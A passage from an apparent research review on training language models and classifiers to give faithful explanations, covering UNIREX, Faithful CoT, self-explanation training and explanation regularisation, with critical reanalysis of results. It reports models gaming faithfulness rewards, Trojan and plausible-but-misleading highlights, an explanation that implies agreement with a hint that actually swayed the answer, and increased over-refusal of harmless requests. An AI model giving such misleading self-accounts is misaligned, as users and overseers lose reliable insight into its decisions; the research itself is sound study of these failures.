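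The guarantee is also limited to which words the predictor received, and doesn't cover how the predictor used them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the position or number of the highlighted words could encode the label, as the full stops and commas did in the earlier example. They call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether this was possible, they trained another classifier to guess a pipeline's decision from the pattern of highlighted positions, without seeing the words. On film reviews, its guesses were 69% correct for an early pipeline from 2016 and 54% correct for FRESH, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the pattern contained information about the label, though it doesn't prove that the predictors used it.

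The user also can't tell from the guarantee why the selector chose those words. In the running example, the hard part is weighing the complaint against the praise. If the selector has in effect already done that and passes on only "wonderful", the predictor has nothing left to decide, and the highlight leaves out the weighing. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more worrying example, in which a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its length. A selector might have learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and, from human examples, to highlight words like "disappointed". The user would then see a plausible reason for a decision that actually depended on the word "Iran".

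Their alternative reverses the order. The classifier first labels the full text, a selector then picks some words, and a final check confirms that the classifier gives the same label when given only those words. This is as accurate as the classifier's ordinary predictions, and the selection cannot have influenced the label. But it guarantees less, because the highlighted words support the label while the classifier may also have used other words.

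### How UNIREX works

UNIREX trains the classifier and the highlighter together. The classifier, or task model, reads the full text and predicts a label. A second component, the extractor, gives every word a score, and the highest-scoring words become the highlight. Chan and colleagues used the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, so a nine-word review would have between one and about five highlighted words. Training minimises a loss with three terms:

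total loss = task loss + a × faithfulness loss + b × plausibility loss

The weights a and b set how much each kind of explanation quality matters. The task loss is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the correct label. The plausibility loss penalises the extractor when its scores differ from highlights people made.

The faithfulness loss is built from the two deletion scores. It uses the same penalty as the task loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. With the numbers from the earlier deletion test, where "wonderful" was the highlight, the penalties are:

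| Text the classifier reads | Probability of "positive" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Without "wonderful" | 0.35 | 1.050 |
| Only "wonderful" | 0.85 | 0.163 |

comprehensiveness term = 0.105 − 1.050 = −0.945

sufficiency term = 0.163 − 0.105 = 0.058

Lower is better for both terms. The comprehensiveness term falls when the classifier does badly without the highlighted words, and the sufficiency term falls when it does well with only those words. The classifier could lower the comprehensiveness term without limit by becoming ever more wrong on the review with the highlighted words removed, so UNIREX sets a minimum value for each term.

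The top-k step, which keeps the highest-scoring words and drops the rest, makes the extractor hard to train for faithfulness. Training works by calculating how a tiny change to each number in the model would affect the loss. A tiny change to the score of "dull" normally leaves the same words highlighted, so the faithfulness loss doesn't change and can't be used to improve the score. If the extractor is a separate model, UNIREX therefore trains it only to match the human highlights, and uses the faithfulness loss only to train the classifier to depend on the words the extractor picks.

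This is a sensible way to build a new classifier, but the result is not an explanation in the usual sense. If the faulty classifier that relies on "ending" went through this training, the extractor would highlight "wonderful" from the start, because people do, but the highlight would become faithful only if the classifier learned to rely on that word. The highlight would look the same even if the training only partly worked. A separate extractor would also fail the sanity check of Adebayo and colleagues, since scrambling the classifier's numbers would not change the highlights.

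This problem is smaller when the extractor and classifier share an encoder, the large part of the model that turns words into activations, and each has its own small output layer. All three losses then train the encoder, so both components work from the same internal representation. With separate encoders, the extractor has more capacity to imitate people.

UNIREX needs few human highlights. On SST, an extractor trained with highlights for 0.5% of the training sentences (about 35) scored around 0.75 for agreement with people. With highlights for every sentence, it scored 0.83 to 0.86.

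*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) removed the obstacle more directly. It estimates how the selection would change if the scores changed, and uses that estimate to train the extractor for faithfulness as well. It beat the previous best combined score by 11% on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3% on commonsense questions.

### What the combined score hides

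Chan and colleagues tested UNIREX on two sets of film reviews, commonsense questions, reading comprehension and the sentence-pair task. Their headline result is that it beat the strongest earlier method by an average of 32.9%. This figure refers to a combined score. For each measure, the worst method in the comparison gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in between:

rescaled score = (method's score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

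The combined score is the average of faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. Averaging the published results for the five datasets gives the following picture:

| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Task performance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 3 steps | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Saliency-guided training | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| A2R+P (select-then-predict) | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
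| UNIREX without human highlights | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| UNIREX, separate encoders | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The 32.9% is the relative increase from 0.62 to 0.82. A2R+P, the strongest earlier method, is a select-then-predict pipeline with added training on human highlights. UNIREX with a shared encoder matched it on plausibility and scored lower on faithfulness. The whole advantage came from accuracy, which matters because few people want a classifier that is usually wrong, even if its explanations are good. But a reader who saw only "32.9%" in a paper about faithful explanations would probably expect the explanations to be more faithful.

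The faithfulness column is slightly unfair to UNIREX because A2R+P's predictor receives only the selected words, which automatically gives it a perfect sufficiency score of 0. On comprehensiveness alone, UNIREX with a shared encoder averaged 0.31 and A2R+P averaged 0.15.

The comparison is also unfair to integrated gradients, which Chan and colleagues limited to 3 steps to keep the amount of computation similar. With 1,000 steps, its comprehensiveness on SST was 0.278, close to the 0.302 of shared-encoder UNIREX. UNIREX was still clearly better on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.113 against 0.195), and was about 2,000 times faster.

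The most faithful version of UNIREX used no human highlights. It took its highlights from integrated gradients and trained only the classifier to fit them, so the highlights at least started from what the classifier was doing. Making highlights look right to people apparently made them somewhat less faithful, though the extractors also differed in other ways.

### Does a better score mean a better explanation?

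UNIREX trains on the same two scores used to evaluate it, so it could learn the kind of trick that Hsia and colleagues demonstrated. Training rewards the classifier for low confidence when the highlighted words are removed from a review. Its confidence could drop because it relies on those words in complete reviews, or merely because it detects that words are missing.

An experiment that Chan and colleagues ran to check their design choices sheds some light on this. They trained classifiers on SST to fit several kinds of highlight, including deliberately bad ones:

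| Highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, no faithfulness training | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Random words | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Words that people marked | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Words that people did *not* mark | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Integrated gradients, with faithfulness training | 0.292 | 0.171 |

After faithfulness training, random highlights scored better on comprehensiveness than integrated gradients did without it. Words that people had rejected scored about as well as words they had marked. The training can evidently raise comprehensiveness for almost any highlight, so a high score after it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

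Sufficiency seems harder to inflate, because a classifier cannot learn to recognise a favourable review from "the" and "is" as easily as it can learn to be unsure when words are missing. Random and rejected words both scored worse on sufficiency than untrained integrated gradients. UNIREX's gains on sufficiency are therefore more convincing than its gains on comprehensiveness.

Training on one score also did little to improve the other. With only the comprehensiveness term, shared-encoder UNIREX reached 0.350 on comprehensiveness but a poor 0.310 on sufficiency. With only the sufficiency term, it reached 0.166 on comprehensiveness and 0.152 on sufficiency. If the training had made the highlights more faithful in general, both scores should have improved.

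A fair test would use a measure that played no part in training, such as one that replaces the highlighted words with fluent alternatives. Chan and colleagues report only the two deletion scores. These held up fairly well on datasets the model had not seen, which shows that the trained behaviour is stable but doesn't establish that it is the right behaviour.

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini found that their classifier's highlights were less faithful when its prediction was wrong. This weakness matters more to users, because a person who wants to contest a mistaken decision needs a faithful explanation of it. Sufficiency worsened from 0.049 for correct predictions to 0.157 for wrong ones, although the highlights still resembled human ones fairly closely. The training makes this drop in faithfulness likely, because people mark the evidence for the correct label and the faithfulness loss uses that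 label too, so the system isn't taught to show the evidence behind a mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to any training for plausibility. A user wants to understand how a model reached its decision and gains nothing from being persuaded that it was correct. If the decision is wrong, they argue, a convincing highlight turns an innocent mistake into something closer to a lie. The objection is strongest for public-facing systems. A developer has a better reason to train a classifier on human highlights when the aim is to stop it from relying on the word "ending", provided that someone then checks whether the training worked.

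### What the user study measured

Chan and colleagues also showed five people highlights for 50 SST sentences. In one task, they saw a sentence with its highlights and guessed which label the model had given. In the other, they also saw the label and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlights fitted it.

| Highlights shown | Correct guesses | Fit with the label (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – |
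| Human highlights | 81.2% | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, separate encoders | 83.6% | 3.96 |
| Saliency-guided training + human highlights | 80.8% | 3.64 |
| UNIREX, integrated gradients + human highlights | 72.0% | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2% | 2.97 |

People found the UNIREX highlights about as convincing as human ones, which is a good result for plausibility. It doesn't show whether the highlights are faithful, because the participants could not see whether the classifier had used the highlighted words. The guessing task doesn't show this either, because a highlight can reveal the label however the classifier arrived at it, and the participants never had to predict the label of a changed sentence.

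People who saw *no* highlights guessed most accurately. The comparison is not exact, because that condition involved no model and a guess counted as correct if it matched the sentence's true label. But the UNIREX classifier was right about 94% of the time on SST. If its mistakes were unrelated to people's, a person who ignored the highlights and just judged the sentence would have matched it about 87% of the time. These results show no sign that the highlights helped anyone understand the classifier, and they may have been a distraction. Highlights also have little to add when the texts are this short.

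The A2R+P result shows how plausible highlights can mislead. For the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", its highlights resembled the human choice of "bad" and "ridiculous", but it had predicted "positive". Participants who saw only the highlights guessed wrong on such sentences, yet they were more confident with A2R+P's highlights than with those of any other trained method. There were five participants and they often disagreed, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

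### Highlights for large language models

All these experiments used classifiers that are tiny by today's standards. UNIREX was built on BigBird-Base, a 2020 model that picks from a fixed set of labels or answers. A large language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece may depend on different parts of the input, so what a single highlight should explain is less clear. Joint training also requires access to the model and permission to change it, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

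More recent work has mostly returned to attribution algorithms. According to Sun, researchers have adapted them to models that generate text and to answers longer than one word, and they typically calculate highlights afterwards, without retraining the model. This avoids the risk of training a model to make its explanations look better than they are, but, as before, nothing makes the highlights more faithful. Meanwhile, much of the field has moved from highlights to free-text explanations and written reasoning, which a language model can produce itself and training can change directly.

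## Can language models be trained to explain themselves faithfully?

Free-text explanations are harder to train than highlights because nobody can write the correct one in advance. In the running example, one classifier relies on "wonderful" and the other on the mere mention of an ending. A person asked to explain either classifier's "positive" label would probably write that the praise outweighs the complaint. If a developer trained two language models that rely on the same cues to copy that sentence, both would produce it, but it would be false for the second. The correct explanation depends on how each model behaves, so the developer has to find it by experimenting on each one.

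Training that changes a model's explanations can also change its answers, so an explanation that was correct at the start of training may be wrong by the end.

### Computing the answer from the written reasoning

An older approach avoids the problem by using the explanation to produce the answer. Language models often do better on hard questions when they write out their reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. But Lyu (2024) points out in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* that the answer doesn't have to follow from the reasoning, because the model still has the question when it answers and can ignore what it wrote in between. In one example, a model worked through a puzzle about selling Lego sets and got a total of $200, then answered that 0 sets were left. The correct answer was 2, and the model's answer appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

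Lyu's thesis describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model first translates a question into simpler sub-questions and writes a line of code to answer each one. An ordinary program, such as a Python interpreter, then runs the code to get the answer. For example, if the question is how many cars are in a car park after 2 join the 3 already there, the model writes one line that stores the 3, another that stores the 2 and a third that adds them. The answer, 5, must come from those lines because the language model doesn't produce the answer itself.

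With Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, this method beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten datasets. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 72.3% on school mathematics and from 48.5 to 58.9% on puzzles about family relationships. The method also made some mistakes easy to see. One question asked how much a man's weight would differ after five weeks between a breakfast that makes him lose 1.25 pounds a week and one that makes him gain 1.75. The program subtracted the weekly loss from the weekly gain and got 2.5 pounds over five weeks, when it should have added them and got 15. Because the explanation was faithful, a user who read the last step could work out why the answer was wrong.

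However, the guarantee covers only the second stage. Nothing shows how the model got from the question to the program. For the film review, a program might add 3 points for "wonderful", subtract 1 for "dull" and return "positive". The label would follow from the points, but the program wouldn't show why the model chose those points. Select-then-predict highlights have much the same weakness. The program method also needs questions that can be expressed in code. On general-knowledge questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 63.0%.

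### Copying explanations built from the model's own behaviour

If people can't write the correct explanations, a developer can try to generate them from experiments on the model. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with two versions of Tulu-2, which is built on Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. For each text, they blacked out one word at a time and found the word whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. They then turned that word into an explanation in one of three styles:

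| Style | What the model has to write | Example for the film review |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The most important word | "wonderful" |
| Redaction | The text with that word blacked out | "The plot is dull but the ending is ____" |
| Counterfactual | The text with a word changed so that the label flips | "The plot is dull but the ending is terrible" |

They trained a separate model for each style and task on about 50,000 of these examples. To test an explanation, they made the edit it implied and checked whether the model's label changed. For the larger model, which has 13 billion parameters, the share of explanations that passed on a set of tweets rose in every style:

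| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redaction | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The test is strict, which makes the scores in the first two rows look poor. If a tweet contains two sad words, blacking out either one may leave the label unchanged, even if the explanation is faithful. The attribution examples that Doi and colleagues constructed for training passed only 30.4% of the time, and with two possible labels, no other choice of a single word could have done better. So 25.5% is fairly close to the best possible score. Training the model on the correct labels for the tweets, without any explanations, left the attribution score at 14.1%, so the improvement did not come from getting better at the task. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the larger model's redaction and counterfactual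 scores fell slightly after training on explanations.

It matters more whether the training carries over to tasks the model hasn't practised, and attribution training did. A model trained to name the key word in tweets improved by 7.2 percentage points on the sentence-pair task and 4.4 points on news topics. It named words like "not" and "hate" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it had not just memorised a list of emotional words. Redaction and counterfactual training mostly failed to carry over. The redaction result is puzzling, because blacking out the key word requires the same judgement as naming it.

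Training a model in one style of explanation also improved its explanations in the other styles on the same task. A model trained only to name important words got better at blacking them out and at rewriting the text to flip the label, which suggests that it learned something about its own behaviour as well as a format. But all three styles are much more rigid than the explanations people get from a chatbot. For example, a one-word edit cannot show that praise outweighs a complaint.

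### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

Cheah and colleagues wanted to train ordinary free-text explanations, so they gave the model no examples to copy. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or a hint into the question and ask again. If the answer changes, the insertion was influential.
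3. Give the model the changed question with its new answer and have it write 16 explanations.
4. Give each explanation a reward of 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.
5. Adjust the model so that explanations with above-average rewards become more likely.

In one example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. An explanation of the second answer earns the reward only if it mentions the secrecy.

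The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B used two kinds of insertion: a random adjective or adverb, and a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A."

Before using reinforcement learning, the researchers tested whether the models could learn to recognise influences at all. They used supervised training, in which a model learns from examples with the correct response, to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For Qwen, the correlation between its replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for hints. (The paper's text and tables disagree about some of these scores; these are from the tables.) But when the same models explained their answers in sentences, they still left the influences out and often wrote that the inserted word had made no difference. An end user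 who doesn't suspect a particular influence won't ask about it, so they gain little from a model that reports influences only when asked directly.

Reinforcement learning did teach disclosure. These are the scores on Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it:

| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | Held-out tasks, before | Held-out tasks, after |
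|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The improvement on familiar tasks is large. On held-out tasks, the best result, Qwen's 0.691 after hint training, is impressive but exceptional. Llama's hint training carried over only partly, and random-word training hardly carried over at all. The hints came from a short list of templates about friends, relatives, colleagues and teachers, so a model could learn to watch for those phrases in any question. The 0.691 therefore shows that Qwen disclosed a familiar kind of influence in unfamiliar questions, but not that it would disclose a new kind.

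There is only weak evidence that the training transfers to new kinds of influence. Cheah and colleagues report a single score of 0.178 as a sign that Llama had learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure. They write that this model was trained on random words and tested on hints, which would be the more surprising direction. In their table, however, 0.178 is the score for training on hints and testing on random words, and the score for the reverse is only 0.057. On familiar tasks, Qwen showed no clear transfer in either direction.

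### Did the models game the reward?

A model can earn rewards without becoming more faithful, so Cheah and colleagues made half of the insertions influential and half harmless. A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would then earn the reward only half the time. They also checked whether the models copied large parts of the question to be sure of including the right word, and found no significant increase in copying. Explanations became shorter, especially when they left the insertion out. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention a harmless word by accident, but they can also omit context that a reader needs.

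The published examples show a problem that these checks would miss. In one, Qwen had to say whether a description of a cyclist riding down a road implied that he was fixing his bike. It answered "no", but switched to "maybe" (option C) when the question added that a colleague had chosen that answer. After hint training, its explanation gave the usual reasons and then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." The explanation earned the full reward because it mentioned the colleague. But a reader would conclude that the model had checked the colleague's answer and agreed with it, when the colleague's opinion had changed the model's answer.

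The opposite error also occurs. When the experimenters changed "several people" to "several educated people", Qwen changed its answer from "yes" to "no". After random-word training, its explanation was that the description gave no information about the people's education level. That seems to be the right reason, but it received no reward because the software checked for the word "educated". A better detector might fix both errors, perhaps another language model that judges whether the explanation mentions the added word's influence, though a model could learn to exploit that too.

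### What if the model changes during training?

Cheah and colleagues recorded only once, before training began, which insertions were influential. If the model's answers changed later, it was rewarded for describing its earlier behaviour. They acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from the model's answers shifting towards the old records, but they did not measure this shift.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer would change if part of the input, such as a hint, were removed. They took the correct responses from the original model and kept them fixed throughout training. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B either way. The response marked correct would still be that the answer changes, while a faithful explanation of the trained model would be that it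 stays the same.

The trained models usually described their current behaviour, even though the training never rewarded them for doing so. Where the old and new behaviour differed, their explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests. The explanations fitted the old behaviour better when the loss did not include a penalty for moving away from the model's original answers.

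In another experiment, Guo and colleagues updated the records throughout training and deliberately made some of them wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70% of the records matched the model's current behaviour and disappeared at 60%, so slightly outdated records seem to be acceptable. This is encouraging for Cheah and colleagues' work if their models' answers stayed mostly the same, but nobody has checked whether they did. Guo and colleagues also trained each model on a single narrow task and asked it directly about one known cue, which is much easier than getting it to mention the cue unprompted in an ordinary explanation.

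### Rules that describe many answers

All these explanations concern one answer at a time. A user may also want to know how a chatbot behaves in general, for example which requests it will refuse. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to state rules about its own behaviour and rewarded it when the two agreed. The reward can be used to change the stated rule to fit what the model does (explanation training) or to change what the model does to fit the rule (behaviour training).

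Researchers first tried explanation training on a task where the truth was known. A model had learned to imitate biased coins from examples of their flips, and had to state each coin's probability of landing heads. On coins left out of the explanation training, its stated biases matched the true ones with an R² of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect fit. A model told the true biases of the other coins did only slightly better, at 0.69.

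For refusals, an outside model read the stated rule and wrote new requests that the rule implied Llama would refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before explanation training and 92% after, and it still complied with 99% of the requests that the rule implied it would accept. The rules stated after training also helped the outside model predict Llama's responses to borderline requests, removing about four-fifths of its errors. The original rules had made those predictions slightly worse. The normalised gain used by Mayne and colleagues rose from −0.09 to 0.81.

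Behaviour training cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. It also made the stated rules even less useful for prediction, with a gain of −0.29. A developer who wants better explanations should therefore train the explanations, although mixing the two kinds of training achieved much of both benefits.

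A model's behavior can also agree with its stated rule just because the rule is vague. Pres and colleagues found that models often ended up claiming to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation. That may be true by the model's own idea of safety, but it doesn't tell a user which requests the model will refuse. They therefore required each rule to name what the model would not write, what it would write and under what conditions. They also had a panel of language models with conflicting ethical outlooks judge whether a response followed the rule, expecting the judges to disagree about vague rules. Even then, the training data had to include both requests the model would refuse and requests it would answer. Qwen3 8B complied with so many requests that there were few refusals for its rules to describe.

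### Describing the model's internal calculations

The methods so far treat the model as a closed box and compare its explanations with its answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about their own internals, using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. There were three kinds of question:

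| Question | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does this direction in the activations respond to? | A direction that is active at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" responds to city names | Descriptions in an online catalogue, written by another language model |
| What happens if activations from one text replace those in another? | Would putting activations from "Rome" into a sentence about Paris change "France" to "Italy"? | Making the replacement and recording the output |
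| What happens without this part of the input? | Would the answer change without the hint? | Removing the hint and recording the answer |

For the first kind, the experimenters inserted the direction into the model's input where a word would normally go. A language model then judged how close the resulting description was to the one in the catalogue, and a simulator used the description to predict where in a text the direction would be active. For the other two kinds, the experimenters compared the model's reply with what had actually happened.

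Training raised the share of results that Qwen3 8B predicted exactly from 5% to 64% for activation replacements and from 9% to 83% for hint removals. Questions about what a direction responds to were harder to score because the catalogue of descriptions was unreliable. For example, one direction was active at phrases such as "rather than", but the catalogue described it as responding to technical terms about computing. The trained model correctly said that it responds to comparisons and contrasts, and the judge gave that answer zero. A person reviewed 100 answers that had scored zero and found that poor catalogue descriptions caused more of those scores than the trained model's ordinary mistakes did.

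Li and colleagues also tested whether a model explains itself better than another model does. They trained several models to answer the same questions about one target:

| Target and question | Target explains itself | Another model explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, activation replacement | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama) |
| Llama, activation replacement | 48.6% | 41.7% (Qwen) |
| Qwen, hint removal | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama) |
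| Llama, hint removal | 63.8% | 56.7% (Qwen) |

Each model was better at explaining itself, so the advantage can't be due to one of them being more capable. On the catalogue descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when explaining itself, while even a model from the same family with nearly nine times as many parameters scored at most 74.1. Llama also learned to explain itself with less data, reaching 71% of its final score with under 1% of the training examples, compared with 35% for Qwen.

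This advantage seems to come from similarity between models, not from being the same model, although Li and colleagues describe it as privileged access to a model's own internals. Llama 3 8B, a slightly older version with nearly identical activations, scored 77.0 on the same descriptions, no worse than the target. The models also didn't depend heavily on the internal state they were asked about. When the experimenters withheld the activations in the replacement task, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, so it could work out most of the answers from the text.

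In this study, a copy of the target model learned to explain the original, which stayed fixed, so strictly speaking no model explained itself. This setup suits researchers studying a finished model. A company that wanted its chatbot to explain itself would have to either run both models or release the copy as the chatbot. If it released the copy, it would have to check that the explanations still described the copy.

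## Do faithful explanations help a model generalise?

A model can explain itself faithfully on new tasks without being any better at them. Evidence that faithfulness generalises, such as Qwen's disclosure of hints in held-out questions, therefore doesn't settle the older claim that a model with faithful explanations is more accurate on new data.

A faithful explanation doesn't make a model more accurate by itself. For the faulty classifier that relies on the word "ending", highlighting that word is a faithful explanation, but showing someone the highlight doesn't change the classifier. Accuracy can improve only if a developer uses the highlights to change the model, and most of the research has tested one way of doing so.

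### Training a model to use the words people mark

Explanation regularisation means training a model so that the words it relies on match the words people mark as relevant. It adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

As in saliency-guided training, λ sets the weight of the second term. An attribution method scores each word, and the explanation loss measures how far these scores are from people's marks, which are 1 for relevant words and 0 for all others. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce both terms. Only the training examples need marks, so the finished classifier works without them.

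Suppose the faulty classifier's scores for "The plot is dull but the ending is wonderful" are 0.9 for "ending", 0.1 for "wonderful" and 0 for everything else, and people marked only "wonderful". With the mean absolute error over the nine words as the formula, the result is:

explanation loss = (|0.9 − 0| + |0.1 − 1|) / 9 = 0.20

If training swaps the two scores, the loss falls to 0.02. If the scores are also faithful, the classifier now relies on "wonderful" and should stop classifying "the ending is terrible" as positive.

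But if the scores are unfaithful, training can move the highlight to "wonderful" while the classifier keeps using "ending". Even with faithful scores, the marked words might not be the best evidence in new texts. Explanation regularisation therefore tests the claim only indirectly, because something other than faithfulness may explain a success, and the attribution method or the choice of marked words may explain a failure.

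### Three kinds of new data

The main evidence in favour comes from Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, who trained BigBird-Base, the model behind UNIREX, on two tasks. One was to judge the sentiment of short film reviews from SST. The other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using a dataset called e-SNLI. They then tested the models on three kinds of new data:

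| Test | What is new | Data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen datasets | The texts come from another source | Amazon products, Yelp restaurants, long film reviews ("Movies"); MNLI sentence pairs | Accuracy, or F1 for sentence pairs |
| Contrast sets | Small edits to real examples change their meaning | IMDb film reviews; LIT sentence pairs | Share of cases where the model gets the original and every edited version right |
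| Functional tests | Templates produce examples that test one skill, such as coping with negation or typos | Flight reviews; sentence pairs | Failure rate |

F1 combines precision, the share of cases given a label that should have it, with recall, the share of cases that should have the label and are given it.

They obtained the word scores with three extractors. Input-times-gradient multiplies the numbers that represent a word by their gradients. The attention extractor reads the attention weights in the model's last layer, which set how much each word contributes when the model combines information from different words. The last extractor was UNIREX's trained one. They paired each extractor with six formulas for the explanation loss. For the faulty classifier above, the formulas give:

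| Alignment criterion | What it penalises | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | The size of each difference | 0.20 |
| Mean squared error | The square of each difference | 0.18 |
| Huber loss | The square of small differences, the size of large ones | 0.09 |
| Binary cross-entropy | Low scores for marked words | 0.26 |
| KL divergence | Low scores for marked words | 0.26 |
| Order loss | Marked words that score below the top unmarked word | 0.79 |

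These criteria are less varied than they look. With scores between 0 and 1, the Huber loss is always half the squared error, so using it is the same as using squared error with half the λ. For yes-or-no marks, the paper's formulas for cross-entropy and KL divergence are identical. Yet with UNIREX, cross-entropy scored 74.7% on Movies and KL divergence scored 91.0%. The software probably used fuller versions of the formulas, but the 16-point gap also suggests that the results are noisy.

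### What Joshi and colleagues found

On familiar data, explanation regularisation made no significant difference. On unseen datasets it often seemed to help. The table shows results for ordinary training and a selection of the 18 combinations of extractor and criterion:

| Training | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
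| Input-times-gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input-times-gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| UNIREX, absolute error | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

The error rate on Movies fell by more than half with input-times-gradient as the extractor and absolute error as the criterion. Attention was the most consistent extractor and beat ordinary training on all four unseen datasets with all six criteria.

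The contrast sets gave a similar result for film reviews. The share of IMDb cases where the model got every version right rose from 73.9 to 81.5% with input-times-gradient and absolute error. For sentence pairs, the same model's accuracy on edited examples rose from 43.7 to 52.0%, but the share of cases with every version right barely changed, from 16.8 to 17.5%. Four of the six input-times-gradient models scored slightly lower than the ordinarily trained model on that stricter measure. These models got more individual examples right but were no better at following a change in meaning, which contrast sets are supposed to test. On the functional tests, input-times-gradient lowered the average failure rate, attention had mixed results, and UNIREX raised it.

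UNIREX scored below ordinary training in 16 of its 24 comparisons on unseen datasets. Joshi and colleagues trained its extractor to match people's marks but left out the faithfulness loss to save computation, and they suggest that this may be why it did badly. If so, it would be direct evidence that faithfulness matters for generalisation, but they didn't train the same extractor with and without that loss to find out. It's also plausible that learning to imitate people's marks took capacity away from the main task, if the extractor shared an encoder with the classifier.

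### How solid are the gains?

Each figure is an average of three training runs that differed only in their random starting numbers. For ordinary training on Movies, the standard deviation across those runs was 6.8 percentage points, so at least one run probably went badly. Every comparison on Movies uses this unstable baseline, so attention's 24 wins out of 24 are much weaker evidence than 24 independent wins would be.

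Joshi and colleagues call the gains from input-times-gradient with absolute error statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce gains that large less than 5% of the time. However, applying their test to the printed averages and standard deviations gives about 14% for Movies and 8% for MNLI. The order loss passes on MNLI, at about 3%, but the same combination did worse than ordinary training on all three unseen review datasets. Testing 18 combinations on four unseen datasets makes 72 comparisons, so three or four should pass by chance even if the method did nothing.

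There may also be a copying error. The MNLI scores for ordinary training and for five of the six input-times-gradient models reappear in the contrast-set results as accuracies on the original LIT sentences, with the same standard deviations. Different measures on different datasets would not agree to two decimal places six times, so one set of figures is probably wrong.

Other results in the paper make it doubtful that the models learned much from the particular words people marked:

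- Marking every word that appears in a general list of emotional words, without anyone reading the reviews, worked about as well as marking each review by hand. With input-times-gradient and absolute error, accuracy on Movies was 95.8% with the list and 95.5% with individual marks. The list did worse on the functional tests.
- More marks did not reliably help. When the researchers chose the reviews to mark by a rule based on low importance scores, Movies accuracy was 96.5% with 5% of the training reviews marked, 95.3% with 15% and 93.5% with half.
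- In an experiment on annotation time, half an hour of marking, enough for 16 reviews, improved results on unseen datasets about as much as 24 hours spent labelling 615 new reviews.

The last result would be very useful to a developer with a small budget if it held up, but it is hard to believe that 16 marked reviews taught a model which words matter in restaurant and product reviews. More likely, the extra loss term made training steadier, or three runs were too few to give a reliable result.

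### A repeat with fifteen runs

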